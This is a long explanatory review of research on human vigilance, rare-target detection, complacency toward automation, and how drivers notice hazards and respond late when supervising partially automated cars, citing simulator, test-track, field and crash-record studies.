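According to *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, the British air force commissioned the psychologist Norman Mackworth in 1943 to find out why its airborne radar operators were missing German submarines. He devised a test in which a pointer moved round a blank clock face in regular steps and occasionally jumped two steps at once. People watched it for two hours and pressed a key whenever they saw a double jump. Mackworth reported in *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948) that they missed about one in six double jumps in the first half-hour and more than one in four after that. Even highly motivated people could not stay attentive for the whole session, according to *Revisiting the Concept of Vigilance*.

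Psychologists call this fall in detection the vigilance decrement. According to *Underload on the Road*, most of it happens in the first 15 minutes, after which performance levels off. A driver could therefore be well past the steepest part of the decline before an ordinary commute ends.

Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton (2018), in *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles*, looked for the same decline in a simulated automated car. *Will automated vehicles take the stress out of driving* (2018), a summary from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, gives the details. For 40 minutes, 22 young adults watched vehicles that had stopped at intersections. They had to press a button on the steering wheel when they saw one stopped in a dangerous position, which the car's automation could not detect. By the end they were catching 30% fewer hazards than at the start, and their responses tended to be slower.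 They also found the task difficult and stressful.

Automation seems to contribute to the decline. *Mind the road* cites a later experiment by Greenlee and colleagues in which people got worse at telling hazards from harmless vehicles during automated driving but not during manual driving. In the paper's own simulator study, response times rose slightly over the automated drive and stayed fairly stable over the manual one, but neither time nor driving mode had a significant effect overall.

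Nobody knows how large the decrement is on real roads. Cabrall and colleagues (2016) reviewed experiments on driving and vigilance and found that the experiments had little in common with the classic laboratory tasks. Studies in simulators and on roads also gave people different instructions. Greenlee's participants knew what kind of hazard to expect and had a button for reporting it, which made their job easier than a real driver's. But they were in no danger, so they had less reason to concentrate.

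### Is the watcher bored or overworked?

Psychologists disagree about why detection falls. According to underload theories, monotony leaves people drowsy or lets their minds drift. According to overload theories, sustained watching is hard work that uses up mental resources faster than people can replenish them. *Conflict and control in error monitoring during sustained visual discrimination* describes experiments that support the overload theories, in which accuracy fell more over time when people also had to hold locations in memory. In a 2019 follow-up, Greenlee and colleagues made the supervised drive more demanding by making vehicles more frequent and hazard locations less predictable, and people detected fewer hazards.

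The theories make opposite predictions about the effect of giving a watcher an extra task, and Mishler and Chen tested these predictions in *Boring but Demanding*. They showed 117 people a 45-minute video of a partly automated drive. A car passed in the opposite lane every two seconds, and 68 of the 1,350 cars crossed the centre line. Everyone pressed a key when they saw a car cross. Some people did nothing else, some also answered eight easy questions, such as whether January is the first month of the year, and some also answered eight questions about the road, such as what the speed limit was.

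Across all the participants, the hit rate fell from 98.7% in the first quarter of the drive to 93.8% in the last. That sounds small, but it means that misses rose nearly fivefold, from 1.3% to 6.2%. The false-alarm rate was 2.7% in the first quarter and 2.1% in the last. Putting these averages into the signal detection formulas gives a rough idea of what changed:

First quarter: d′ ≈ 2.22 + 1.93 = 4.15, and c ≈ −0.15

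Last quarter: d′ ≈ 1.54 + 2.04 = 3.58, and c ≈ 0.25

People became worse at telling dangerous cars from harmless ones (lower sensitivity) and wanted more evidence before responding (a stricter criterion). Mishler and Chen found the same two shifts using different measures. They interpret the lower sensitivity as a sign of overload and the stricter criterion as a sign of disengagement, so they think both explanations are partly right.

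The people who answered general knowledge questions detected 98.0% of the hazards, compared with 94.5% in each of the other groups. Neither overload nor underload alone explains this, because with overload both kinds of question should have reduced detection, and with underload the questions about the road should have improved it too. Mishler and Chen suggest that the road questions did help by engaging people, but that they also competed for people's visual attention, which cancelled the benefit. This is plausible, but an explanation that allows opposing effects to cancel would fit almost any result.

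The result suggests that an occasional brief diversion could help a supervisor. But the researchers timed their questions so that none coincided with a hazard, and no one could guarantee that timing in a real car.

### Why rare things are harder to find

People can miss rare things even when they have not been watching for long. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) gave people an artificial baggage-screening task. People missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Other researchers have since found this "prevalence effect" with mammograms, skin lesions and driving hazards.

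Some of this is what a sensible observer would do. If hardly any bags contain a weapon, a vague suspicion about a bag is probably wrong. Signal detection theory can calculate how strict the observer should be. Let p be the proportion of cases that contain a target. To keep the total cost of errors as low as possible, the observer should say "yes" only when the evidence is at least β times as likely to come from a target as from noise:

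β = [(1 − p) / p] × [cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss]

In the standard model, this corresponds to a criterion of:

c = ln β / d′

The hit rate is then Φ(d′/2 − c) and the false-alarm rate is Φ(−d′/2 − c), where Φ is the inverse of z and converts a z-score back into a proportion.

Suppose d′ is 2 and a miss and a false alarm are equally bad. At 50% prevalence, β is 1 and c is 0, so the ideal observer detects Φ(1), or about 84%, of targets. At 1% prevalence, β is 99 and c is 4.60/2 = 2.30, so the hit rate drops to Φ(−1.30), or about 10%, even though d′ is unchanged. The table also includes the case where prevalence is 1% and a miss is worse than a false alarm.

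| Prevalence | Cost of a miss, compared with a false alarm | Criterion (c) | Targets detected | Misses in 10,000 cases | False alarms in 10,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Same | 0 | 84% | 793 | 793 |
| 1% | Same | 2.30 | 10% | 90 | 5 |
| 1% | 10 times | 1.15 | 44% | 56 | 158 |
| 1% | 99 times | 0 | 84% | 16 | 1,571 |

If misses and false alarms are equally bad, the ideal observer makes 95 errors in 10,000 cases at 1% prevalence. Someone who never looked and always said "no" would make 100. Looking is therefore barely worthwhile unless misses are worse than false alarms, as they clearly are when the target is a bomb or a stopped car. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the target's rarity is no reason to be strict about saying "yes".

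When targets are rare, real observers shift their criterion less than an ideal observer would if misses and false alarms were equally bad. If the participants in the 2005 experiment had a neutral criterion at 50% prevalence, their 7% miss rate implies a d′ of about 2.95. An ideal observer with that sensitivity would miss 53% of targets at 1% prevalence, but the participants missed 30%. Even this smaller shift may be much too large for baggage screening and driving, because misses there can do so much harm.

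*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Rarity made people's criterion for reporting a target stricter by an average of 1.8 standard deviations, a very large effect, but had no consistent effect on sensitivity. The true shift in criterion may be smaller, because small studies reported the largest effects and the researchers could obtain usable data for fewer than half of the eligible comparisons. Rarity seems to affect professional searchers about as much as it affects novices.

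The shift was larger when people learned after every answer whether they had been right. When targets are rare, this feedback mostly confirms "no" answers. Caruso and colleagues cite an experiment by Song and Wolfe in which people watched for road hazards, and rarity made them less willing to report a hazard only if they received feedback. Real drivers get no explicit score, which might partly protect them. But each time a driver does nothing and the journey continues safely, that outcome is also a kind of feedback in favour of doing nothing.

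A stricter criterion may not be the only cause. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had 60 people search for a T among Ls. The T appeared on 10% of trials for some people and on 50% for others. After one in four trials, the researchers asked whether the person's mind had wandered. People missed more targets when it had, and once the researchers accounted for mind wandering, the targets' rarity added little to their predictions of misses.

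Dewis and colleagues are right not to attribute the whole prevalence effect to mind wandering. They measured mind wandering but did not control it, so something else could have caused both the wandering and the misses. The link between target rarity and mind wandering was also clear only on trials that contained a target, even though people could not know in advance which trials those would be. What they saw may have influenced what they said they had been thinking about.

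If mind wandering explains much of the effect, telling people to be less strict about what they report as a target would help less than the signal detection account suggests. Occasionally showing people known targets reduces misses, but Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, found the benefit was mostly limited to the kind of target shown.

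### Watching a machine that works

The people in these experiments had to find the targets themselves, whereas supervisors have a reason to look elsewhere because the machine they watch is already doing the job.

Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) argues that designers automate a task because they consider people unreliable, but leave the parts they cannot automate to people. The operator must then check that the machine is working and take over when it is not. The machine is there because it does the task better than the operator, yet the operator must judge whether it is doing the task well. Without practice, the operator also loses the skills needed to take over.

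Bainbridge knew of Mackworth's research and thought it unrealistic to expect a person to monitor for unlikely faults. An alarm could do this instead, but then somebody has to notice if the alarm stops working. Automatic control can also hide a gradually developing fault by compensating for it until it no longer can, and the operator then faces a sudden emergency. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful systems, which seldom need human intervention, may require the greatest investment in training.

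*Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) tested how an automated system's reliability affects how well people check it. People in a simple flight simulation steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated system watched for engine faults, and they had to step in when it missed one. The automation's reliability stayed the same for some people and alternated between high and low every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, people with constant reliability detected roughly a third of the automation's failures, compared with about four fifths for those with variable reliability.

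In a second experiment, people only had to monitor the engines, and they detected nearly all the failures whether or not the automation's reliability varied. The poor detection in the first experiment therefore depended on people having other things to do. Unlike the vigilance decrement, which affects people who only watch, complacency seems to come from moving attention to other tasks. Someone supervising an automated car can easily find another task, such as reading a map or a phone.

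### Is it wrong to check less?

Moray and Inagaki (2000) argued in *Attention and Complacency* that a missed failure does not show that the operator was complacent, a term that implies fault. Nobody can watch everything at once, so even someone who divides their attention perfectly will miss some failures. To demonstrate complacency, researchers would have to work out how often the operator should have checked and show that the operator checked less often.

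A simple model shows how this could be done. Suppose a machine fails at random λ times an hour, each check costs the operator an amount a, and each hour that a failure goes unnoticed costs h. If the operator checks every T hours, a failure goes unnoticed for T/2 hours on average:

Cost per hour = a/T + λhT/2

The total loss is lowest when the time between checks is T = √(2a/λh). If a machine becomes 100 times more reliable, the operator should check it a tenth as often. Each failure then goes unnoticed for ten times as long, which looks like complacency, but failures are so much rarer that the total loss falls by nine tenths.

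The model suits a slow industrial process better than a car, where a late check is no use at all. Suppose instead that every failure causes harm H unless the driver looks within a time w. Checks that are further apart than w catch only a fraction w/T of failures:

Cost per hour = a/T + λH(1 − w/T) = λH + (a − λHw)/T

The best T is now either w or infinity, so checking only now and then is never best. If the burden of a glance is smaller than the harm it can be expected to prevent (λHw), the driver should look at least once in every period of length w. If the burden is larger, the driver should not look at all.

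This may explain why sensible people supervise badly. A driver who has never seen the car fail may estimate λ as close to zero and decide that looking is wasted effort. The driver may also give too little weight to harm to others, such as the person in the stopped car. Given these estimates, the driver's behaviour would be rational but still far too risky. On this view, blaming drivers for laziness is less useful than correcting their estimates or having the car do more of the watching.

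Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the later evidence in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* and concluded that complacency affects experts as well as novices, occurs when other tasks compete for attention, and does not go away with simple practice. People who allocated their limited attention sensibly would also check automation less when they had other tasks, so the review does not settle whether people check less than they should.

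### Four weeks with a partly automated Volvo

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology studied how drivers change as they get used to automation. They lent people in the Boston area a Volvo S90 for four weeks and filmed them. The car's Pilot Assist is a Level 2 system, and Volvo intends drivers to keep at least one hand on the wheel while using it.

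Reagan, Teoh and colleagues (2021), in *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial*, found that the first ten drivers became more likely to handle a phone or take both hands off the wheel the longer they used Pilot Assist. Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2024), in *Rinse and repeat*, reanalysed those drivers' data as group A and added 19 more drivers. The table shows the percentage of driving time that drivers spent doing something else with their hands and eyes, such as eating, grooming or using a screen.

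| Group | Manual driving, weeks 1–2 | Manual driving, weeks 3–4 | Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 | Total hours of Pilot Assist analysed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (10 drivers) | 12.1% | 16.8% | 5.7% | 18.8% | 2.6 |
| B (10 drivers) | 12.8% | 9.6% | 7.4% | 24.7% | 3.0 |
| C (9 drivers) | 15.2% | 18.7% | 31.8% | 33.7% | 25.9 |

In groups A and B, people were at first less distracted with Pilot Assist than when driving manually, as one might expect if a new system attracts attention. By the last two weeks, distraction with Pilot Assist had more than tripled. Group A also went from having both hands off the wheel 0.5% of the time to 6.2%, while group B almost never let go. (A correction to IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020) says that drivers became 17 times as likely to take both hands off over the month. In the 2024 report,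 17 is the comparison with manual driving, and the odds rose 9.6-fold over time.)

These increases are based on very little driving. Group B's figure of 24.7% comes from a total of about 36 minutes of Pilot Assist use by ten people, and most of the distraction was eating, grooming and similar activities. The rise in group A's overall distraction was not statistically significant, although the rise in hands-off driving was.

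Group C provides far more data and differs in that distraction was high from the start. But its members each used Pilot Assist for about two hours in the first two weeks, compared with about 16 minutes over the whole month in group A, so group C may have gone through the same change within days. Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2025), in *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers*, likewise suggest that frequent driving on roads where the system works well could speed up the change.

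Other explanations are possible. Volvo had updated the software between groups, and the new version kept the steering active on more stretches of road. The researchers had also emphasised the system's benefits when training group C and its limits when training the others. The study measured distraction rather than missed hazards, so it shows that people checked less but not how this affected their safety.

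### How these effects combine with blindness

Inattentional blindness can occur without a long period of monitoring or a reliable machine. People who miss the gorilla are watching a short film and do not know it is coming, whereas people in prevalence experiments know what they are looking for and that it will eventually appear. Change blindness does not depend on rarity either, since it also affects people searching for a change that keeps recurring.

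In a car, one of these effects can lead to another. On a long, uneventful drive, the driver's mind tends to wander, leaving their eyes on the road but their attention elsewhere, as in inattentional blindness. Because hazards are rare, the driver is then slower to believe a faint impression of something ahead. Dewis and colleagues note that eye-tracking studies have found people less likely to look at rare targets and more likely to dismiss them after looking.

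Reliability also creates more opportunities for change blindness. In group A, the average spell of distraction with Pilot Assist grew from 8.6 seconds to 15.9 seconds over the month. At 70 mph, a car covers nearly 500 metres in that time. A driver who does not look up misses the motion that would reveal a change in the traffic or in the car's mode.

An invented example shows how the losses multiply. Suppose a fresh driver is looking at the road when 90% of hazards appear, and detects 90% of those. They will detect 81% of all hazards. If months of reliable service reduce the first figure to 70%, and fatigue and the rarity of hazards reduce the second to 75%, the driver will detect only 53%. If a camera made the driver look at the road 90% of the time again, they would detect 68%.

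## What drivers notice and miss when the car steers itself

The percentages in the last example are invented, but researchers have tested what real drivers notice in simulators, on test tracks and on public roads. Drivers miss a lot even when they do all the driving themselves, so not every hazard they miss while supervising automation can be blamed on it.

### What drivers miss without automation

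Strayer and colleagues had people drive a simulator with and without talking on a mobile phone, then gave them a surprise memory test on the billboards they had passed. Jalal Eddine, Mulatti and Biondi (2024), in *On investigating drivers' attention allocation during partially-automated driving*, report that these drivers were just as likely to look at a billboard while talking on the phone, but recognised fewer of them. The conversation seems to have reduced how much they took in without changing where they looked.

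People miss hazards as well as things that don't matter to safety, such as billboards, which a driver with little attention to spare might sensibly ignore. Pammer and colleagues showed people photographs taken from inside a car, each for 1.5 seconds, and asked whether the road looked safe. After one photograph that contained something unexpected, the researchers asked whether people had seen anything besides the cars, trees and streetlight. Wulff and Thomas (2021), in *The Dynamic and Fragile Nature of Eyewitness Memory Formation*, report that 10% of people did not mention a child running towards the road. More than half did not mention an adult or child standing close to it, even though they were looking for danger. A real driver would get more than one glance, however, and some of those who said no may have had a faint impression of a person.

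Saryazdi, Bak and Campos (2019), in *Inattentional Blindness During Driving in Younger and Older Adults*, tested 32 younger adults (average age 25) and 32 older adults (average age 73) in a simulator built around a full-sized car. On each short drive, participants judged whether the car would fit between two rows of parked vehicles, then drove through the gap or around it. A bus shelter sometimes stood just before the parked vehicles, and it might contain a person or a poster of a person. After four of the drives, participants picked what they had seen from four pictures: the right person, a different person and two objects such as a bicycle. The table shows how often they chose the wrong picture.

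| Test | Younger adults, person | Younger adults, poster | Older adults, person | Older adults, poster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 36% | 85% | 40% | 78% |
| 2nd | 14% | 47% | 53% | 69% |
| 3rd | 0% | 46% | 9% | 45% |
| 4th | 13% | 40% | 31% | 36% |

Only the first test surprised the drivers. With the age groups combined, 82% of them chose wrongly after passing a poster and 38% after passing a person. Random guessing would be wrong 75% of the time, so the drivers apparently remembered nothing about the posters. If everyone who missed the person guessed at random, about half missed the person (0.38/0.75 ≈ 0.51). At the end of the experiment, the researchers removed the parked vehicles, and everyone then saw what was in the shelter.

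The two age groups did about equally well overall. Younger drivers learned from one test to watch the roadside and improved immediately, while older drivers took longer. Each percentage in the table comes from at most about 16 people, so the individual figures are not very reliable.

Drivers may have noticed the person more often than the poster because a person could step into the road. This would fit Pammer and colleagues' idea that people pick out objects in a scene according to their importance. For example, a child beside the road should attract more attention than a rubbish bin in the same place (De Oliveira Faria and Gabbard, 2025, *Inattentional Blindness with Augmented Reality HUDs*).

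In both simulator studies, another task took up the attention that drivers needed to watch the roadside. A car that steers itself removes much of the work of driving, so its driver should have attention to spare, but may not use it to supervise the car.

### An obstacle behind the car in front

In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), Victor, Tivesten and colleagues at Volvo Cars studied how people respond when a reliable automated car fails to deal with an obstacle. In three test-track experiments, 106 drivers each supervised an automated car for 30 minutes while it followed another car. The car in front then pulled out of the lane and revealed a stationary obstacle, and the automation did not respond.

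Their main result concerns 76 of the drivers, 16 from the second experiment and 60 from the third. Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021), in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, reanalysed data from the same 76 drivers. The reanalysis helps explain the original result but is not an independent replication of it.

The researchers gave the 16 drivers written instructions and the 60 drivers classroom training. Both groups learned that they had to supervise the car continuously, could steer or brake at any time, and would need to intervene for things such as objects in the lane. During the drive, an experimenter watched them on video and triggered a reminder if they looked away for too long or too often. Thirty of the drivers also had to keep their hands on the wheel, and received a reminder if they let go for more than five seconds.

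The car travelled at up to 70 km/h (43 mph). The obstacle was either an inflatable car or a rubbish bag, and the driver met it in these stages:

1. About 11 seconds before reaching the obstacle, the car came over a crest and the driver could see it for the first time.
2. At about 8 seconds, the road straightened and the car in front hid the obstacle again.
3. At about 3 seconds, or 60 metres, the car in front moved out of the lane and the obstacle reappeared.
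4. The automated car neither braked nor gave a warning, so the driver had to steer or brake to avoid a crash.

Twenty-one of the 76 drivers (28%) hit the obstacle. (Pipkorn and colleagues round this up to a third.)

| Did drivers have to hold the wheel? | Obstacle | Drivers | Crashed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Inflatable car | 15 | 5 |
| Yes | Rubbish bag | 15 | 4 |
| No | Inflatable car | 15 | 3 |
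| No | Rubbish bag | 31 | 9 |

Having to hold the wheel made no clear difference to whether drivers crashed. Nine of the 30 drivers who had to hold it crashed (30%), compared with 12 of the other 46 (26%). The reminders did keep drivers' eyes on the road, and all but one of the 76 looked ahead continuously for the last two seconds.

### Seeing the obstacle and waiting for the car

Victor and colleagues attributed the crashes to an expectation mismatch, meaning that the drivers saw the obstacle but did not understand that they needed to act. Their looking at the obstacle does not establish that they saw it, since people can look straight at something without noticing it, as in the gorilla experiments. How the drivers behaved and what they said afterwards are better evidence.

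Pipkorn and colleagues searched the videos for the first sign that each driver had recognised something unexpected, such as a change of expression or a stretch of the neck to see further down the road. Drivers typically reacted this way about 7.5 seconds before reaching the obstacle, soon after it came into view, but did not start steering until one to two seconds before reaching it. These early reactions indicate that the drivers were not blind to the obstacle.

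In a follow-up by Gustavsson and colleagues, 95% of the drivers who crashed said they had expected the automation to act, and 77% said they had realised too late, or not at all, that they needed to act themselves.

Inattentional blindness may still have contributed to the crashes. The drivers who crashed generally showed surprise later than the drivers who did not crash, so some may have been slow to notice the obstacle. However, only one person coded the videos, and a change in facial expression is an uncertain sign of what someone has noticed. Another follow-up, by Tivesten and colleagues, found that 70% of the drivers who crashed had paid little visual attention to the road ahead during the preceding half-hour.

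Pipkorn and colleagues' figures imply that 7 of the 8 drivers who hit the inflatable car had started to steer, compared with only 4 of the 13 who hit the rubbish bag. The bag's size may explain the difference. In the third experiment, drivers reacted to the bag about two seconds later than to the car. Some drivers may also have decided that the bag was harmless, but this seems less likely. If drivers had been content to run over the bag, they should have hit it more often than the car, but the crash rates were almost the same (28% and 27%).

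Another problem is that the participants knew they were in a study, with an experimenter and a safety driver in the back seat, so some may have assumed that nobody would let them crash. That would also be an expectation mismatch, but about the experimenters rather than the automation.

Drawing a driver's attention to an obstacle does not help if the driver is already watching it and waiting for the car to brake. Victor and colleagues recommend designing automation so that it either does not rely on the driver at all, or requires the driver to share control and cannot be mistaken for more than an assistant.

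### Trust and late responses

After the obstacle, each driver rated how far they had trusted the automation to handle it, on a scale from 1 to 7. Pipkorn and colleagues compared the 46 drivers who reported high trust with the 26 who reported low trust. (Another four were in between, and none of them crashed.)

| | High trust (46 drivers) | Low trust (26 drivers) |
|---|---|---|
| First visible surprise | 7.6 seconds before the obstacle | 7.3 seconds before |
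| Hands on the wheel, if not already there | 1.2 seconds before | 2.4 seconds before |
| Steering | 1.1 seconds before | 1.9 seconds before |
| Crashed | 21 | 0 |

The two groups' median times to show surprise were about the same, but the median time to begin steering was 0.8 seconds later in the high-trust group, and the car travelled about 16 metres in that time. Pipkorn and colleagues suggest that drivers who expect the car to brake let the obstacle's image grow larger before they act. Piccinini and colleagues proposed the same explanation for slow responses to cruise control failures.

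The drivers rated their trust after they had crashed or avoided the obstacle, which weakens the evidence linking trust to crashing. Someone who has just hit an obstacle may report high trust to explain why they did nothing. Pipkorn and colleagues accept that the result is only an association. High trust also can't be the whole explanation, because 25 of the 46 drivers who reported it avoided the obstacle.

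Better training might prevent crashes if false expectations cause them. In *Driver Expectations for System Control Errors, Driver Engagement, and Crash Avoidance*, Russell, Atwood and McLaughlin (2021) gave 96 people training that described a car's steering system as either more or less capable. The description was wrong in half of the combinations of description and system. People drove the car on public roads and then on a test track, where they also sent texts and watched videos. Halfway through the track session, the car either drifted out of its lane or came upon a slow vehicle that another vehicle had blocked from view.

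People who had heard that the system was highly capable took their hands off the wheel more often on public roads, regardless of what the system could do. But neither the training nor the system's true capability affected how quickly people responded to the surprise. Several drivers in each group left the cruise control to slow the car for the slow vehicle instead of braking themselves. Adaptive cruise control can often slow down for a moving vehicle, so waiting was less of a mistake here than on the Volvo track.

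After the surprise, drivers kept their hands on the wheel and their eyes on the road more than before, but their reported trust did not fall significantly. The hybrid learning rule predicts this pattern after a reliable machine fails. The drivers completed only a few more trials, so the experiment cannot show how long the extra attention would last.

A simulator study, *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, also suggests that drivers using automation can look at a hazard in time and still act late. They made their first relevant manoeuvre later than manual drivers and came closer to a collision. Most manual drivers acted before they had to. Automation clearly affected how soon people looked at the hazard in only one case, a pedestrian who did not step out, and the researchers suspect this result was a fluke.

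### A pink bear on the motorway

People may supervise an automated car better when they have more than half an hour's experience with it. Mueller, Cicchino and colleagues (2021), in *Bears in our midst*, tested this for IIHS with a road version of the gorilla experiment. They mounted an oversized pink teddy bear in a high-visibility jacket on the back of a car. The car overtook each participant three times during a one-hour motorway drive in Maryland, staying two or three car lengths ahead for about 30 seconds each time.

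The participants drove a Mercedes-Benz C300 with partial automation. Eleven regularly used such systems in their own cars, and they drove with the Mercedes's system on. Of the 20 others, half had the system on and half had it off. After the drive, the researchers asked the participants whether they had seen anything odd about the vehicles ahead, and asked those who remembered the bear how many times they had seen it.

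Eight of the 31 people did not recall the bear, 16 recalled it but gave the wrong number, and 7 got both answers right. Almost all the experienced users recalled it, followed by the inexperienced drivers with the system off and then those with it on. Mueller and colleagues suggest that inexperienced users spend attention checking how the car steers and keeps its distance, whereas experienced users can attend to the road.

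This result is evidence against the idea that automation always makes drivers less observant, but the groups are very small. Suppose one of the eight people who missed the bear was an experienced user, and the other seven were split two and five between the inexperienced groups. By an exact test, a difference at least as large as the one between the inexperienced groups would then arise by chance about 35% of the time. The figure would be about 6% for the difference between experienced and inexperienced users of the system.

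The study also had no group of experienced users who drove with the system off, so we can't tell whether automation helped these drivers notice the bear or they were already more observant. People choose to buy cars with these systems, so the buyers are not a random sample of drivers. IIHS's *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* reports that most owners of two of the three systems it surveyed were men, and that most owners of one were over 50. The groups in the bear study were similar in age, sex and driving experience, so those factors are unlikely to explain the result. But the experienced users may have differed in other ways, such as their interest in cars.

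The exclusions could have affected the result too. The researchers recruited 43 people and removed 12, five of them because they kept turning the system off when they were supposed to use it. Those who remained were comfortable leaving it on.

Mueller and colleagues also asked about landmarks on the route. Inexperienced users with the system on averaged 75%, compared with 73% for experienced users and 61% for drivers with the system off. But 80% of the first group already knew the route well, about twice the share in either other group.

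The bear study seems to conflict with the four-week Volvo trial, in which drivers became more distracted as they got used to the automation. CBT News' *Many drivers using partially automated vehicles treat them as fully self-driving* describes a survey in which regular users likewise said they were more likely to eat or text with the system on. The findings are compatible if experience frees up attention but drivers decide how to use it. People on a one-hour drive with four cameras pointing at them and the road may use that spare attention to watch the traffic, while people on their way to work may look at their phones. Mueller and colleagues cite a researcher, Endsley, who drove a Tesla for six months and felt that she had become more aware of the road but that the system also encouraged bad habits.

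The bear also required no response, so the study does not test whether experience protects people from expectation mismatch. A driver could notice the bear all three times and still wait too long for the car to brake for an obstacle. Experience could even make the mismatch worse by strengthening the belief that the car will handle obstacles.

### Where the spare attention goes

Jalal Eddine and colleagues used billboards to study what drivers attend to when driving is partly automated. Twenty-seven volunteers each drove a simulator for ten minutes manually and ten minutes with partial automation, passing ten billboards each time. They then had to pick out the logos they had passed from a set that included 15 new ones.

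| | Manual driving | Partial automation |
|---|---|---|
| Time looking at the road and mirrors | 65% | 42% |
| Billboards looked at, out of 10 | 4.2 | 5.8 |
| Billboards recognised, out of 10 | 4.4 | 6.0 |
| Mental demand, on a scale from 1 to 21 | 19.3 | 10.3 |

With automation, people also recognised about 70% of the billboards they had looked at, compared with 51% without it. A greater willingness to say "yes" cannot explain this difference, because everyone answered questions about both drives in a single test. People seem to have looked at more billboards with automation and taken in more of what they saw.

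Jalal Eddine and colleagues regard looking at billboards as distraction, and think it would make drivers slower to take control. Yet Mueller and colleagues treated noticing a bear on another vehicle as a sign of good awareness. The driver might need to avoid that vehicle, but in both studies people with spare attention noticed something they did not need for driving. Neither study tested whether those people would also notice a hazard. The simulated road in the billboard study had no vehicles ahead and nothing for the automation to get wrong, so looking at billboards may have been a harmless way to pass the time.

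Gaze patterns are just as hard to interpret, because looking around more helps only if the driver looks in useful places. In the bear study, people who answered both questions about the bear correctly spent 6.2% of the time looking towards the sides even when it was not in view, compared with 3.5% for those who missed it. But *Asynchrony of directional auditory warnings and visual information* cites research in which drivers using hands-off automation also spread their gaze more widely, yet looked less often at places that mattered for safety.

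Automation may also reduce the total attention people make available. Solís-Marcos, Galvao-Carmona and Kircher (2017), in *Reduced Attention Allocation during Short Periods of Partially Automated Driving*, recorded electrical activity from the scalps of 20 people in a simulator. Each person completed six drives of about five minutes, three manual and three automated. A tone sounded every second, and participants pressed a button whenever they heard the rarer, high-pitched one.

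The researchers measured two brain responses to the high tones. The N1, about a tenth of a second after a tone, reflects early perception. The P3, about a third of a second after it, reflects identifying what the tone means. The P3 was smaller during automated driving, while the N1 did not change. If automation simply freed up attention for other tasks, the P3 should have grown.

One possible explanation is that people's capacity for attention shrinks when a task demands little of them. Another is that they just make less effort. The effect appeared within minutes, too soon to be the usual fatigue of a long watch. But people still responded correctly to more than 98% of the high tones, and about as quickly as in manual driving. No one knows whether a smaller P3 would make anyone miss a hazard.

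These results are hard to reconcile with the billboard study, in which people processed more of what they saw. The results may differ because people chose to look at the billboards, perhaps out of boredom, whereas the tones were a repetitive chore.

### Messages on the windscreen

Pilots using head-up displays have missed aircraft on the runway ahead, so drivers who read messages on such a display may also miss hazards, even though they are facing the road. De Oliveira Faria and Gabbard studied this risk on real roads. Their participants drove while reading text messages on a head-up display that overlaid graphics on the scene, and also identified stimuli on the road.

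The study distinguishes two ways a message can interfere. A driver may look towards the brake lights of the car ahead without noticing that they have come on, which is inattentional blindness. Or the message may hold the driver's attention and delay a response to something at the edge of the road. Participants knew they had to look for the stimuli, so the method may underestimate how often drivers miss something unexpected. Research with pilots suggests that head-up displays cause inattentional blindness only when an event is truly unexpected.

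Displays can also point out hazards. De Oliveira Faria and Gabbard cite two studies in which drivers were less likely to miss pedestrians or braking vehicles that had boxes drawn around them. These boxes have a serious limitation for someone supervising an automated car, because the car can draw them only around things its sensors have detected. Drivers who get used to the boxes might look less carefully for hazards that don't have one, much as the surgeons who saw outlines of important structures missed the loose screw.

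### Crash and insurance records

If automation makes drivers miss hazards or respond late, cars that have it might crash more often. IIHS (2024) and its affiliate, the Highway Loss Data Institute, looked for safety effects of partial automation in insurance claims and police reports for Nissan and BMW cars. They found little evidence that it prevents crashes, but they also did not find that it causes more.

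The Highway Loss Data Institute compared insurance claims for damage to other people's vehicles. Claims were 8% less frequent for Nissan Rogues with forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking, but neither adaptive cruise control nor Nissan's partial automation reduced them further. For BMWs and Minis, claims were 13% less frequent with warning and emergency braking, and 25% less frequent with adaptive cruise control as well, but partial automation did not significantly reduce claims further.

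Jessica Cicchino of IIHS then analysed police reports from 17 US states for 2013–22, focusing on the kinds of crash that partial automation might prevent. She at first found an apparent benefit for the Rogue.

| Equipment on the Rogue | Front-to-rear crash rate, compared with cars that had no crash avoidance features |
|---|---|
| Collision warning and emergency braking | 49% lower |
| The same, plus adaptive cruise control | 54% lower |
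| The same, plus partial automation | 62% lower |

Going from 54% to 62% means the remaining crashes fell by about 17%, from 46 to 38 for every 100 crashes among cars without the features. But the apparent benefit of partial automation was just as large on slow roads, where drivers have little reason to switch it on. The differences were also greatest in the dark, and Rogues with partial automation were more likely to have good headlights. IIHS concluded that the headlights, or something else about these cars or their owners, probably accounted for the reduction.

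The records did not show whether the automation was on at the time of a crash. This matters because most drivers use it only occasionally. Suppose it is on for a tenth of the driving in which crashes of a certain kind happen. The total would then fall by only 10% if it prevented every such crash while it was on, and rise by only 10% if it doubled the crash rate while it was on. HLDI's claims also covered all types of road, so minor low-speed collisions would further dilute any effect on motorways.

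The lack of a clear increase in crashes is therefore consistent with the Volvo experiments. Those experiments measured how often people crash when they meet an obstacle that the automation ignores. Crash rates also depend on how often drivers meet such obstacles, which may be very rarely. The cars' other features could also hide the effects of poor supervision. Emergency braking prevents some of the crashes that inattentive drivers would have, and adaptive cruise control tends to keep cars further apart.

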